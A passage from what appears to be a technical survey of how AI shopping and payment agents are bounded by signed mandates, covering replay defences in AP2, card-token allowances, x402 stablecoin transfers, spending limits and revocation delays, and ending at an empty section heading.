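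Taken literally, the rule for agents would also rule out recurring purchases, because a successful order never produces a rejection receipt. AP2's recurrence constraint is presumably intended as an exception. Aviv and colleagues adopt that reading in their security analysis, assuming that verifiers must not accept a closed mandate more than once and may accept several closed mandates under one open mandate only if its recurrence and budget constraints allow it. They still list replay among the threats to version 0.2. They score it 6.3 out of 10 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 when several agents can use the same authority at once, both in the medium band.

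### A replay test on the first version of AP2

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and two colleagues, all at eBay, examined what happens to mandates when agents retry, run tasks in parallel and write mandates to logs. Aviv and colleagues identify the protocol in that paper as AP2 version 0.1. The specification required valid signatures and expiry dates, but Lan and colleagues found that it did not require verifiers to reject a mandate that had already been used or to confirm that it had reached the intended merchant.

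They propose a gateway between the agents and the payment system. For each request, the gateway verifies the signature and rejects a mandate older than a set window, such as 60 seconds. It then computes a hash of the context:

*H*_ctx = SHA-256(task ID ‖ agent ID ‖ merchant ID ‖ scope)

The symbol ‖ means the values are joined. If the result differs from the context hash inside the signed mandate, the gateway rejects the request. Otherwise, it tries to store the mandate's nonce with a command that succeeds only if the nonce is not already stored. Because the command is atomic, only one of two simultaneous copies can pass.

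Lan and colleagues wrote the gateway in Python, placed it in front of a mock merchant and sent it simulated requests. They also tested each safeguard separately.

| Checks in use | Same mandate repeated in the same context | Mandate moved to another context |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Context hash added | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Nonce record added | Blocked | Not blocked |
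| Both added | Blocked | Blocked |

The full gateway stopped 100% of the attacks and the basic verifier stopped none. In a run with a sample of 5,000, the gateway rejected no legitimate requests. These percentages follow almost directly from the design, because the basic verifier had no check for repeated or redirected mandates. The separate tests are more informative because they show that neither safeguard can replace the other.

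The speed results suggest that the checks add an acceptable delay. At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. At the same load, the signature took 2.5 milliseconds, the nonce record 1.0 and the context hash 0.2. A real deployment would take longer if the nonce record had to stay consistent across several data centres.

Memory use peaked at about 12 MB, but the test lasted only ten seconds, enough for about 100,000 nonces at that rate. If memory grows in proportion, a 60-second window would still need only about 72 MB. The gateway can discard nonces after 60 seconds because it rejects mandates older than that, which would not work for the café owner's month-long open mandate. Under version 0.2, a short window could apply to the closed mandate, but the record of spending under the open mandate would have to last the whole month.

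If the gateway deletes a nonce too early, someone could replay the mandate. The gateway starts the 60 seconds when it first sees the nonce, but judges the mandate's age by the timestamp in it. If the issuer's clock runs ahead, the mandate can stay valid after the gateway has deleted the nonce. Keeping each nonce until its mandate expires would avoid this.

The gateway also uses up the nonce before the payment is made. If the payment then fails, an honest retry looks like a replay and the agent needs a new mandate. A nonce records only whether somebody has used a mandate, not how much money remains, so the design needs a reservation step to enforce a budget. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot stop an agent that an attacker has manipulated into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

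According to Aviv and colleagues, AP2 version 0.2 added defences against replay. The current text ties each open mandate to one agent key and each closed mandate to one signed checkout, and merchants must check the checkout hash. These rules cover most of what the context hash was meant to do. They don't fully replace the nonce record, because verifiers don't have to refuse a second use of an open mandate unless a constraint requires them to count uses.

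### *Provable Authority*: reservation inside an organisation

A company needs to know whether a payment fits the mandate and whether the person who delegated the authority still had it to delegate. Blackburn and colleagues, five executives of the technology company ChainIT, describe a system that checks both before a payment. It applies the same checks whether a person or an agent starts the payment.

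The system uses an authority record, a versioned document listing who may act for the organisation, in what role, within what limits and with whose approval. A manager can grant an agent part of her authority if the record allows it. The grant stays on file permanently, but the system checks the current version of the record each time the agent tries to pay. If the organisation has since reduced the manager's authority, the old grant is no longer sufficient.

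For each payment, the system builds and hashes a standard description of the transaction, including the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency, fees and payment method. Unlike AP2's payee field, the hash covers the account number. If a fraudster replaces a supplier's bank details after a manager has approved a payment, the hash changes and her approval no longer applies.

The system then reserves the amount against the agent's limits and issues an execution credential. The credential works once, for one transaction, and expires within seconds or minutes. The rail adapter, a program next to the payment system, recomputes the hash from the actual payment instruction, confirms that the credential is unused, marks it as used and submits the payment. The payment can proceed only if all ten conditions on a fixed list are true, including current authority, a reservation, any required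 approvals, a matching hash and an unused credential.

Blackburn and colleagues illustrate the design with a fictional company, Acme. Its procurement agent may pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 a transaction and $25,000 a month. A $3,800 invoice is paid without human involvement. Later, two $4,000 requests arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly limit remains. The reservation ledger processes them in turn, so the first succeeds and the second fails because only $1,000 is left. A $50,000 payment to a new supplier exceeds the agent's authority, so Acme's finance director and a second approver must both approve the same transaction hash. Their approval does not change the agent's limits.

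In the $50,000 case, the system reserves the money while the two people decide, so that no other payment can use it. It then checks the policy and the authority again before it issues the credential. Reserving money this way might let a hijacked agent block legitimate payments by submitting many large proposals, so a company would probably want to limit how much pending proposals can reserve.

Reservations can also expire, and the paper does not specify what happens if one expires while the outcome of a payment is still unknown. If the expiry released the reserved capacity, the overspend from the timeout example could happen again. An implementation should suspend the expiry until the outcome is known.

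The paper offers only the Acme scenario as a demonstration and reports no implementation results, speed measurements or attack tests. The reservation and the single-use credential rest on well-established methods, so there is little reason to doubt that they can work. It is less certain that a company could route every payment through them. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that banks and card networks do not generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so enforcement depends on the rail adapter. An agent that also has a saved card number or a bank login can pay without going through the adapter, and the reservation ledger will not record the payment.

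## Matching the payment instrument to the mandate

A mandate authorises a payment but does not move money, so the café owner's agent also needs a payment instrument to pay the roaster, such as a card token, a bank transfer or a signed stablecoin transfer. If the mandate caps an order at £300 but the agent pays with a saved card number, the bank will approve or decline the charge without checking it against the cap. A mandate's limit is enforced only if the instrument has the same limit or its operator checks the mandate before paying.

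With a bank transfer, the bank pays the amount in the instruction to the account it names, so another program has to check the mandate's limits first, as Blackburn and colleagues' rail adapter does.

### Card tokens with built-in limits

A card token is a string that stands in for a card number. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe developed for purchases through AI assistants, uses a token that works for one purchase. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the steps:

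1. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and checks out with it.
2. OpenAI sends the card details and an "allowance" to the merchant's payment provider.
3. The provider returns a token limited by that allowance.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, which uses it to complete the sale.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* reference defines six required fields for the allowance: the maximum amount, the currency, the merchant, the checkout session, the expiry time and a usage pattern, for which "one_time" is currently the only option. For a £290 coffee order, the allowance would set a maximum of 29,000 pence, identify the roaster and the checkout session, and perhaps expire after an hour. If the roaster then tried to charge £310, the provider should refuse before any money moved. The payment provider Adyen documents the same fields, so the format is not limited to Stripe.

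The allowance names one merchant and covers one purchase, so it matches a closed mandate much better than an open one. It can't include the owner's list of two roasters or her £900 monthly total. Her agent would need a new token for every order, and the software that requests the tokens would have to track spending against that total.

Even for one order, how well the allowance matches the mandate depends on how that software fills in the fields. If it copies the £300 ceiling from the open mandate instead of the £290 total, the roaster could charge £10 too much. The allowance also identifies the checkout session by an ID, whereas AP2 uses a hash of the signed basket. If the roaster swapped the beans for a cheaper blend within the same session and kept the price the same, the charge would still satisfy all six fields.

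The request also has no field for the principal's signature, so the provider learns what limits OpenAI set but has no proof that the buyer agreed to them. Software could put a hash of the mandate in the request's free-form metadata, but the protocol doesn't require anyone to check it.

The provider's independence from the merchant matters too. OpenAI lets some merchants connect directly if they store card details in their own vaults and meet the top level of the card industry's security standard. Such a merchant enforces the limits on itself. The buyer could dispute an overcharge with her bank later, but the protocol makes no outside party responsible for preventing it.

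Mastercard's tokens for agents give the card network a more central role. Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before the agent can pay with an "agentic token" (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*). The agent can enter a version of this token in the card fields of an ordinary checkout page, so the merchant does not have to rebuild its site. Merchants with a deeper connection also receive "purchase intent data", including the basket, the transaction limits and the period for which they apply.

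Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, says the tokens allow "programmable transaction-level controls", but he does not list the controls or say who declines a payment that breaks one. The intent data helps a merchant show later what the consumer wanted. It limits the payment only if somebody checks the payment against it before approving.

Mastercard's Brice van de Walle said in April 2026 that 99% of card issuers could support agentic tokens, according to Vorniceanu (2026), in *MPE 2026 Strategic talks*. He expected broader adoption to take another two to three years. The 99% figure measures whether issuers can process the tokens, not whether they check payments against a consumer's instructions.

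### How an x402 payment works

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. It exists on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, where a program called the token contract records who owns what. The token contract makes a transfer if the signed data passes a fixed set of checks, without review by a bank or card network.

Coinbase's x402 protocol lets software pay for web services with stablecoins. The name comes from HTTP 402, the web server code for "Payment Required". Mastercard's demonstration with the marketing agency used x402 for the agent's nine payments, according to The Block.

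Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* traces one such payment for a tool that counts words. The agent requests the tool, and the server replies with its price, its account and a 60-second time limit. The agent then signs a transfer of 1,100 units of USDC, a dollar stablecoin, which comes to $0.0011. The signed transfer has six fields:

- the payer's account
- the payee's account
- the exact amount
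- the earliest time at which the transfer is valid
- the latest time at which it is valid
- a nonce, which the token contract accepts only once

The agent sends the signed transfer to the server, which checks it. A third company, the facilitator, then normally submits it to the blockchain and pays the network's processing fee (gas). The Agentic AI Foundation's example used a real signature but simulated this last step.

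The agent's message also contains the web address of the tool it is buying. That address is outside the six signed fields, so the token contract never receives it. A mandate could limit the payment to a particular tool and facilitator, but the token contract would enforce neither condition.

### The authority gap

You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, call this difference the authority gap. They treat a mandate *M* as a set of permitted histories, where a history is a sequence of transactions on the blockchain. A mandate to pay 290 USDC for one coffee order permits two outcomes: one payment of exactly 290 to the roaster on the agreed terms, or no payment. The signed authorisation σ also has a set of histories, namely everything that someone who holds it could make the blockchain accept. The gap is

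Ex(*M*, σ) = Auth_K(σ) ∖ Auth(*M*)

Auth(*M*) is what the mandate allows, and Auth_K(σ) is what the signature allows under payment configuration *K*. The symbol ∖ means everything in the first set that is not in the second. If nothing is left, the signature matches the mandate exactly.

You and colleagues sort the possible violations into nine classes, which can overlap. For the coffee order they would be:

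- **Wrong payee:** the money reaches someone other than the roaster.
- **Too much at once:** one transfer exceeds 290 USDC.
- **Too much in total:** several transfers together exceed 290 USDC.
- **Late payment:** the transfer happens after the deadline.
- **Wrong submitter:** someone other than the chosen facilitator triggers it.
- **Wrong order:** the roaster's system accepts it as payment for another order at the same price.
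- **Wrong network:** the money moves on a different blockchain.
- **Leftover authority:** more money can leave the account after the order has been paid for.
- **Ignored cancellation:** the transfer happens after the owner has withdrawn it.

An instrument can avoid all nine and still not match the mandate. For example, an allowance of 290 USDC lets the spender take 145 twice, although the mandate permits only one payment of 290.

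### Twelve configurations and 31,800 trials

You et al. worked out from the published rules which violations each of 12 configurations would allow. Three use allowances, where an owner lets a "spender" draw money from the owner's account. Three use Permit2, a separate contract that manages such permissions. The other six use signed transfers like those in x402, with or without added protection.

| Configuration | Who can submit the payment | Violations still possible |
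|---|---|---|
| Allowance for the exact amount | Named spender | Wrong payee, late payment, wrong order |
| Unlimited allowance | Named spender | Wrong payee, too much at once, too much in total, late payment, wrong order, leftover authority |
| Allowance granted by signature | Named spender | Wrong payee, late payment, wrong order |
| Usual x402 transfer | Anyone with the signature | Wrong submitter, wrong order |
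| Transfer that only the payee can submit | Payee | Wrong order |
| Plain Permit2 transfer | Named spender | Wrong payee, wrong order |
| Permit2 with a fixed payee | Anyone with the signature | Wrong submitter, wrong order |
| Permit2 with fixed payee, submitter and order | Facilitator | None of the nine |
| Usual x402 transfer with the mandate's terms in the nonce | Anyone with the signature | Wrong submitter |
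| Payee-only transfer with the terms in the nonce | Payee | None of the nine |
| Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol | Facilitator | None of the nine |
| MandateLock, the researchers' own design | Facilitator | None of the nine |

To test these predictions, the researchers copied the code of live contracts, including USDC's, from Coinbase's Base network and ran it locally. They generated 300 random mandates for each configuration and tried one attack from each class. In eight of the nine attacks, the attacker controlled the party allowed to submit the payment, as if someone had hacked the facilitator.

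Twelve configurations and nine attacks give 108 combinations. You et al. left out two because the network itself prevents the attack, and tested the other 106 with 300 mandates each, for a total of 31,800 trials. Every trial matched the prediction. All 3,600 honest payments also went through for the exact amount.

The number of trials somewhat overstates the evidence, because all 300 mandates in a combination always gave the same result. You et al. suggest reading the tests as 106 checks of how the code behaves. They wrote the predictions, attacks and scoring, and two of the Permit2 versions are their own implementations. But the predictions follow from published rules and most of the tests ran on the code of live contracts, so the results for the usual x402 transfer seem solid.

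### Why anyone can submit the usual x402 payment

The usual x402 transfer calls `transferWithAuthorization`, which checks the payer's signature, the payee, the amount, the validity period and the nonce, but not who submitted the transfer. This lets any facilitator pay the gas on the agent's behalf. It also makes the signed transfer a bearer token, which the server or a network intermediary could submit as easily as the facilitator.

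The designers of the transfer format, EIP-3009, knew about this. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) notes that the format's security guidance recommends receiveWithAuthorization, an alternative that works only when the payee submits the transfer.

Few payers seem to follow that advice. You et al. sampled 26,653 USDC authorisations redeemed on Base between 4 May and 16 November 2026, and found that 98.7% had gone through a route open to anyone with the signature. Registered x402 facilitators submitted 97.8% of the transfers whose details the researchers could decode, and none of those transfers used the payee-only function.

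The 98.7% figure measures exposure, not theft. A facilitator normally submits the payment, so a submitter who is neither the payer nor the payee is not a sign of an attack. The signature also fixes the payee and the amount, so if a thief submits the café owner's 290 USDC transfer, the roaster receives 290 USDC and the thief gets nothing. You et al. observed no actual interference.

A stranger could still cause trouble by submitting the payment before the facilitator does. The facilitator's own attempt then fails, and the merchant's system may treat a paid order as unpaid. The stranger could also hold the payment back until just before it expires. In the sample, the median transfer still had 296 seconds left when somebody redeemed it, but 0.6% had more than 30 days left.

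The stranger's remaining option is to pass one payment off as payment for two orders at the same price. A merchant can prevent this by recording which nonce belongs to which order. You et al. report, citing *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, that most x402 deployments check only the payee and the amount. To see how often that could cause confusion, they looked at the first 20 seconds of each sampling period. In that window, 40.1% of the usual x402 transfers had the same payer, payee and amount as another transfer, and an overlapping period of validity.

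Payments so far have been tiny, with a median of $0.0055 and 99% below one dollar. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out that the number of payments does not show the number of customers, because one operator may control many paying and receiving accounts. Coinbase's facilitator submitted 92.5% of the payments that the paper attributes to x402, so the sample mostly describes one company's setup.

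### Putting the mandate's terms in the signature

The repair has two parts, and neither requires changing the stablecoin. The first replaces the random nonce with a hash of the mandate's terms, including the order. The token contract accepts this hash like any other unused nonce. The merchant can recompute the hash from its own price quote and reject a payment for a different order. In the trials, this change alone reduced successful wrong-order attacks on the usual x402 transfer from 300 out of 300 to none.

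The new nonce does not control who submits the payment. For that, the payer has to use the payee-only function. But most merchants have ordinary accounts that cannot run code, so they cannot act as the submitter in a transaction that the facilitator starts. You and colleagues therefore make the signed payee a small program called a recipient contract, which forwards the money. Their version, MandateLock, works as follows:

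1. The owner's wallet shows her the mandate. It signs a payee-only transfer to MandateLock, with the hash of the mandate's terms as the nonce.
2. The facilitator sends the signed transfer and the full terms to MandateLock.
3. MandateLock confirms that the facilitator is the one in the terms and that the payment is on time.
4. MandateLock hashes the terms and calls the token contract with the result as the nonce.
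5. The token contract checks the signature and moves 290 USDC to MandateLock.
6. MandateLock forwards exactly 290 USDC to the roaster and records the nonce and order number.

All the on-chain steps happen in one transaction, so if any of them fails, no money moves. If a hacked facilitator replaces the roaster's account with its own in step 2, the hash changes, the owner's signature no longer matches, and the token contract rejects the transfer.

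You and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

Pr(violation) ≤ Pr(forged signature) + Pr(hash collision)

Both probabilities on the right are negligible with current cryptography, but the assumptions carry more risk. The proof requires a trustworthy wallet, an ordinary payer account and a token contract that keeps working as it does now, although the company behind USDC can change that contract's code. In tests, MandateLock rejected all 10,800 payments in which the researchers had altered the mandate. Of 1,200 unaltered payments, it accepted the 233 that came from a permitted submitter at a permitted time.

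Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol already combines a hash of the payment terms with a recipient contract, but it accounted for only 0.5% of the sample. It can also handle refunds and hold money until a merchant ships the goods. MandateLock does neither, which makes it simpler to audit and cheaper to run.

### The cost in gas and in visibility

MandateLock uses 98,084 units of gas, 25% more than a payee-only transfer without it. The difference was about $0.00018 at November 2026 prices, which would not matter for a 290 USDC coffee order but does for payments of a fraction of a cent. For the median payment in the sample, it raises the settlement cost from 13% of the amount to 16%. Settling several payments together might reduce this cost. Similarly, merchants in Mastercard's pilot can collect an agent's signed vouchers and redeem them later in a batch.

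The more serious drawback is that the owner's wallet no longer shows the merchant when she approves the payment. It displays the signed payee, which is now MandateLock instead of the roaster. You et al. tested this with version 13.33.0 of MetaMask, a widely used wallet. For a direct payment, it showed the merchant's account. With MandateLock, it showed the contract's account and did not name the merchant or the order. Changing the order changed only the nonce on the screen, which is a hash and cannot be read as an order.

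The repair protects the owner from a dishonest facilitator but makes her approval less informed. If a hijacked agent sends her wallet a mandate for the wrong shop, MandateLock will enforce that mandate as written. A wallet could solve this by receiving the full mandate, recomputing its hash and displaying the merchant and order. Until wallets do this, a separate trusted surface has to show her the mandate and compute the hash itself.

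Two alternatives keep the merchant visible. A merchant can run its own recipient contract, so the signed payee is the merchant's account, but this takes technical work. The strictest Permit2 version also shows the merchant, but it requires the owner to leave a standing permission on her account, which phishing attacks exploit.

The study covers only single payments of an exact amount, which correspond to closed mandates. None of its 12 configurations enforces the café owner's limit of four orders and £900 a month. You et al. note that smart accounts, which are blockchain accounts controlled by a program, can support more detailed rules, but did not test any.

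The table shows who enforces each limit once the agent has the instrument. "Provider" means the payment provider or merchant vault that created the card token.

| Limit | Agentic Commerce Protocol token | Usual x402 payment | x402 with MandateLock | Bank transfer through a rail adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Provider | Token contract | MandateLock | Rail adapter |
| Amount | Provider, as a maximum | Token contract | MandateLock | Rail adapter |
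| Expiry | Provider | Token contract | MandateLock | Rail adapter |
| Single use | Provider | Token contract | Token contract | Rail adapter |
| Particular order | Provider, by session ID only | Merchant, if it records nonces | Merchant, by recomputing the nonce | Rail adapter, if the approved description includes the order |
| Who may submit | Provider | Nobody | MandateLock | Rail adapter |
| Total across payments | Software that requests the tokens | Software that controls the wallet | Software that controls the wallet | Reservation ledger |

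## Setting limits and revocation to bound the loss

An agent's blast radius is the most harm it can do with the authority it holds if it errs or an attacker takes it over. For payments, the principal can calculate this figure from the mandate before she signs. Let *c* be the largest single payment, *n* the largest number of payments and *B* the total budget. The most the agent can spend is then

*L* = min(*B*, *n* × *c*)

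The café owner's mandate allows up to £300 an order, four orders and £900 in total. Four orders at £300 would cost £1,200, but the budget limits the loss to £900, which an attacker could spend in three orders. AP2's amount-range, recurrence and budget constraints can set these limits, but all three are optional, so the maximum loss depends on which ones the owner sets.

| Limit left out | Worst case |
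|---|---|
| None | £900 |
| Budget | £1,200, in four orders |
| Number of orders | £900, in any number of orders |
| Ceiling per order | £900, possibly in one order |
| Budget and number of orders | No bound until the mandate expires |

*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, points out that without a limit on the total, valid payments can add up to more than the principal intended through repetition, splitting or timing.

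The formula holds only if one shared counter enforces the limits. Two payment providers with separate counts could let the agent spend £1,800.

### Budgets that multiply

Giving each payee a separate budget can allow much more total spending than setting one overall budget. If each of *k* payees has a budget of *b*, the agent can spend *k* × *b*. *Amend a mandate*, a documentation page from the stablecoin payments platform Dakota, gives the example of three payees with a limit of 10,000 each, which permits 30,000 in total. Adding a ceiling *G* across all payees limits the worst case to min(*G*, *k* × *b*).

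Without an aggregate ceiling, adding a payee raises the total that can be spent even though no individual limit has changed. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the amended mandate has an aggregate ceiling. It treats swapping one payee for another as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget. It always allows a payee to be removed.

A ceiling on the number of payments also satisfies the rule, which leaves a gap. Suppose the mandate with three payees has a ceiling of 40 payments and no cap on a single payment. Adding a fourth payee would still raise the worst case from 30,000 to 40,000. Only a ceiling on the total amount reliably prevents this.

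Changing a limit can also let an agent spend more than the new limit allows. Under Dakota's earlier method, a customer had to cancel the mandate and sign a new one, which reset the count of spending to zero. An agent that had spent 9,000 of a monthly 10,000 could then spend all of a new 20,000 limit, or 29,000 in total. Dakota's amendments, which are still in early access, count the earlier spending toward the new limit, so the same agent has 11,000 left. If the customer lowers the limit below what the agent has already spent, the agent can't make any more payments until the next period.

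Dakota's periods follow the calendar, so an agent with a monthly limit of 10,000 can spend 10,000 on the last day of March and another 10,000 on the first of April. A rolling 30-day limit would prevent this, but the service doesn't offer one. A principal who wants to risk no more than 10,000 in any short period should choose a smaller monthly limit or a single limit for the mandate's whole lifetime.

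### *ActWithin*: counting corrections

Two limits can allow the same legitimate payments but different losses. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a finance agent that must make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving, the payer approves the original recipient and one alternative for each payout, and permits at most one correction. This gives five approved plans, one with no correction and four with one.

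The business later chooses one plan, but the payouts fall due before the system that executes them can verify the choice. In the meantime, the agent holds valid permissions for all eight possible payments. An attacker who takes over the agent can mix payments from different plans.

If the chosen plan corrects the payout of 12, then paying 12 to the original recipient is wrong, and so is paying any of the other three alternatives. The worst-case total depends on how the payer limits the corrected payments.

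| Limit on corrected payments | Wrong payments the agent can make | Wrong total |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 units | 12 to the original recipient, and 4 to each of three alternatives | 24 |
| At most one payment | 12 to the original recipient, and 4 to one alternative | 16 |

The amount cap cannot be lower than 12, because a lower cap would block a legitimate correction to the largest payout. But a cap of 12 also allows three corrections of 4.

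No policy with the same information can guarantee a loss below 16. The plan that corrects the second payout sends 12 to the first original recipient, 4 to the second alternative, and 4 to each of the remaining two original recipients. The payer has approved this plan, so the system must carry it out if the business chooses it. The system cannot tell which plan the business chose, so it must also accept the same four payments when the right plan corrects the first payout. In that case, the 12 and the 4 sent to the second alternative go to the wrong recipients, for a total loss of 16.

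The argument holds only if the system doesn't know which plan was chosen. If signed evidence of the chosen plan reaches the system before every deadline, it can reject all the wrong payments. If only some payments can wait for the evidence, only the others are at risk.

Zheng and colleagues also derive the general result for *n* payments with at most *q* corrections that change only the recipient. Let *H* be the sum of the *q* largest payments. Among the remaining payments, let *S* be the sum of the *q* largest, and let *K* be the largest total that does not exceed *H*. When *q* is less than half of *n*,

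worst case with an amount cap = *H* + *K*

worst case with a count limit = *H* + *S*

In the example, *H* = 12, *K* = 12 and *S* = 4. The count limit can reduce the worst case by at most (*n* − 2*q*) / (2(*n* − *q*)), which is one third for four payments and one correction. The example reaches that maximum, so it shows the method at its best. If all the payments are equal, or the payer allows corrections to at least half of them, the two limits perform the same.

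The reductions in the tests were smaller:

| Payments | Corrections allowed | Reduction in total worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bank transactions from IBM's AMLSim, in batches of 16 to 64 | A quarter of the batch | 16.23% to 16.88% |
| Amounts from a catalogue of test scenarios, in batches of 16 to 64 | A quarter of the batch | 10.12% to 12.52% |
| AMLSim transactions, in batches of 64 | One | 1.32% |
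| 760 original payment sequences from the test scenarios | One | 2.69% |

The first two results are exploratory. Zheng and colleagues widened the range of batch sizes and correction limits after earlier tests showed small gains. They also constructed the batches, recipients and corrections themselves. On the original sequences, the count limit did better in 286 cases and tied in 474. All the percentages compare worst cases under the tightest possible single amount cap. They do not measure how often attacks happen or how much money a business would recover.

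The researchers also ran both limits in MetaMask's delegation software on a local test network. All 37 approved plans for eight payments completed under both limits, and the count limit lowered the worst wrong total by 13.74%. The researchers did not test the method with AP2.

An ordinary count limit achieves the same result if the payer sets it correctly, so nobody needs new software. A payer who allows exceptions, such as a substitute supplier, should limit the number of exceptions as well as their value.

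### How verifiers learn of a revocation

Limits bound the loss over a mandate's whole life. Revocation can stop the agent sooner, but only once the verifiers learn of it.

The simplest method is to have the verifier ask the issuer before each action whether the mandate is still valid. The answer is current, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that every check needs a network request, which slows the transaction. The issuer also learns where the agent is shopping. IETF's *Token Status List* (2024) describes the same privacy problem with website certificates, where an online status check reveals to a third party which site someone is visiting.

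Alternatively, the issuer can publish a list that verifiers download. Under the IETF's Token Status List, each token contains the address of a list and a position in it, and the verifier reads the token's status at that position. One download covers many tokens, so the publisher does not learn which one the verifier is checking. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2025) covers several token formats, including one from the SD-JWT family that AP2 uses for its mandates. By November 2026, the June 2026 revision (Looker et al.) had reached the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as a proposed standard.

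A third method is to send notices to verifiers as revocations happen. Another IETF draft lets servers subscribe to updates to a list of revoked tokens. This is faster than periodic downloads, but a notice can fail to arrive.

A verifier that relies on a downloaded list should refuse every mandate once the list is too old. Suppose the café owner revokes her mandate at noon, but the roaster's system downloaded its list at 11:50 and then lost its connection. If the system kept using the old list, the agent could go on ordering until the end of the month. An attacker able to block the connection could cause this deliberately.

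Racioppi's Mandato refuses all calls when its revocation information is older than a configured limit. With a limit of one hour, the roaster's system would stop accepting orders at 12:50. In general, the delay before a revocation takes effect is at most the time the issuer takes to publish it plus the maximum age of the list. But a failure at the publisher eventually stops legitimate orders too. An hour's interruption is tolerable for coffee, and a verifier could allow an older list for small orders than for large ones.

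The delay also matters legally because, at common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith without notice of the revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore proposes sending each revocation to every counterparty's system, recording when it arrives, and settling by contract who bears losses incurred before then. Without such a contract, the café owner might still have to pay for an order that the roaster accepted at 12:30.

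### Spending during the delay

The possible loss after a revocation depends on how fast the agent may spend. Let *d* be the delay before verifiers refuse the mandate, *r* the permitted number of payments per unit of time, and *B*′ the unspent budget. The loss during the delay is at most

min(*B*′, *r* × *d* × *c*)

with *r* × *d* rounded up to a whole payment. Suppose a research agent may buy data for up to £2 an item, 30 times a minute, and has £500 left. A ten-minute delay would allow £600 of purchases, so the whole £500 is at risk. With a one-minute delay, the agent can spend at most £60.

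Revocation is of little use without a rate limit. The café owner's mandate lets the agent order "on demand", so an attacker could place three £300 orders in seconds, long before she noticed. If she set AP2's frequency to weekly, the attacker could place only one order, and she would have several days to revoke the mandate before the next. The limit would also make the agent somewhat less flexible.

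*VERA* (2026), a paper on revoking delegated authority, similarly describes the exposure as the rate of operations multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delay in spreading the revocation notice. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares several methods by simulating an agent that performs 100 operations per unit of time.

| Method | Maximum operations after revocation | Simulated result |
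|---|---|---|
| Send notice at once, with a delay of 5 units | Rate × network delay | 500 |
| Check the status periodically during use | Rate × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| Let the credential expire after 60 units | Rate × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Let the credential expire after 50 uses | Number of uses | 50 |

The last method gives the same bound however fast the agent works. After 50 operations the agent must request a new credential, and the issuer refuses if the principal has revoked the agent's authority. If each operation is a payment of up to *c*, the loss is at most 50 × *c*. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, puts the overhead of the extra requests at 2% to 10%. The bound applies to each credential separately, so five agents with 50 uses each could perform 250 operations.

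The simulated figures match the formulas exactly because the simulation follows the same rules, so they provide little evidence about real networks. The argument for counting uses does not depend on these figures, because an agent cannot make a 51st payment with a credential limited to 50 uses as long as all verifiers share one count.

Automatic shutdown after a loss has a similar delay. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents whose company set an exposure limit of $250,000. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and a price alert made many of them buy at about the same time. A circuit breaker stopped the agents once the observed loss reached the limit. The final loss was 1.03 times the limit when loss information was instant, but 2.2 times the limit when it arrived 50 time steps late. A shared ledger that reserved part of the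 budget before each order kept the agents within the limit in all 300 runs.

### Work already under way

A revoked agent may have already started jobs that no longer need its mandate. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a worker on a remote queue can still turn a reservation into a purchase after the controlling software has received confirmation of a cancellation, revoked the agent's token and detected that the agent's program has stopped. The worker can do this because the queue accepted a message earlier.

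The proposed remedy first stops the issuer from granting anything more under the old authority. Each provider then installs a fence, a check at the point of execution that refuses any action based on that authority. The system must also account for every message in transit between providers. An action that a provider accepted before its fence was in place still stands, and a worker may continue a job if another principal has independently authorised it.

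The system reports success only if the evidence is complete. If a provider does not answer or cannot show what it has accepted, the result is "indeterminate", which a principal should treat as a continuing risk. In small tests without real providers, a scheduled action still ran after cancellation or revocation alone, but revocation combined with a fence stopped it. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their method cannot certify a shutdown at a provider that offers no way to query, block or confirm its work.

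### Short expiry or revocation

An expiry date limits exposure without requiring anyone to send a notice.

| | Short expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| What ends the authority | The time written in the mandate | A notice from the principal or issuer |
| Longest exposure | The time left before expiry | The publishing delay plus the maximum age of the list |
| If the principal doesn't notice a problem | The authority still ends, unless someone renews it | The authority continues |
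| If the issuer is unreachable | The agent stops when it cannot renew | Verifiers stop when their lists become too old |
| Main cost | Frequent renewal | Status checks and lists |

A mandate that lasts one hour suits a single purchase, but the café owner would have to sign about 720 of them to cover a month of coffee orders. She could instead let a trusted service renew the mandate every hour while her monthly consent stands. To revoke her consent, she would tell the service to stop renewing, and the current mandate would expire within the hour.

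Each renewal must carry forward the total already spent. Otherwise the agent would get a new £900 budget every hour, and the monthly limit would have no effect. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that reissued permissions must draw on the same record of past payments.

If every agent in a chain of delegated mandates has to renew its part, the wait for renewal also grows with the number of links, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* points out. For most payments, a sensible combination is an expiry that matches the task, a rate limit and a revocation list for emergencies. If a verifier often works offline, a short expiry is safer.

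### Harms without a price

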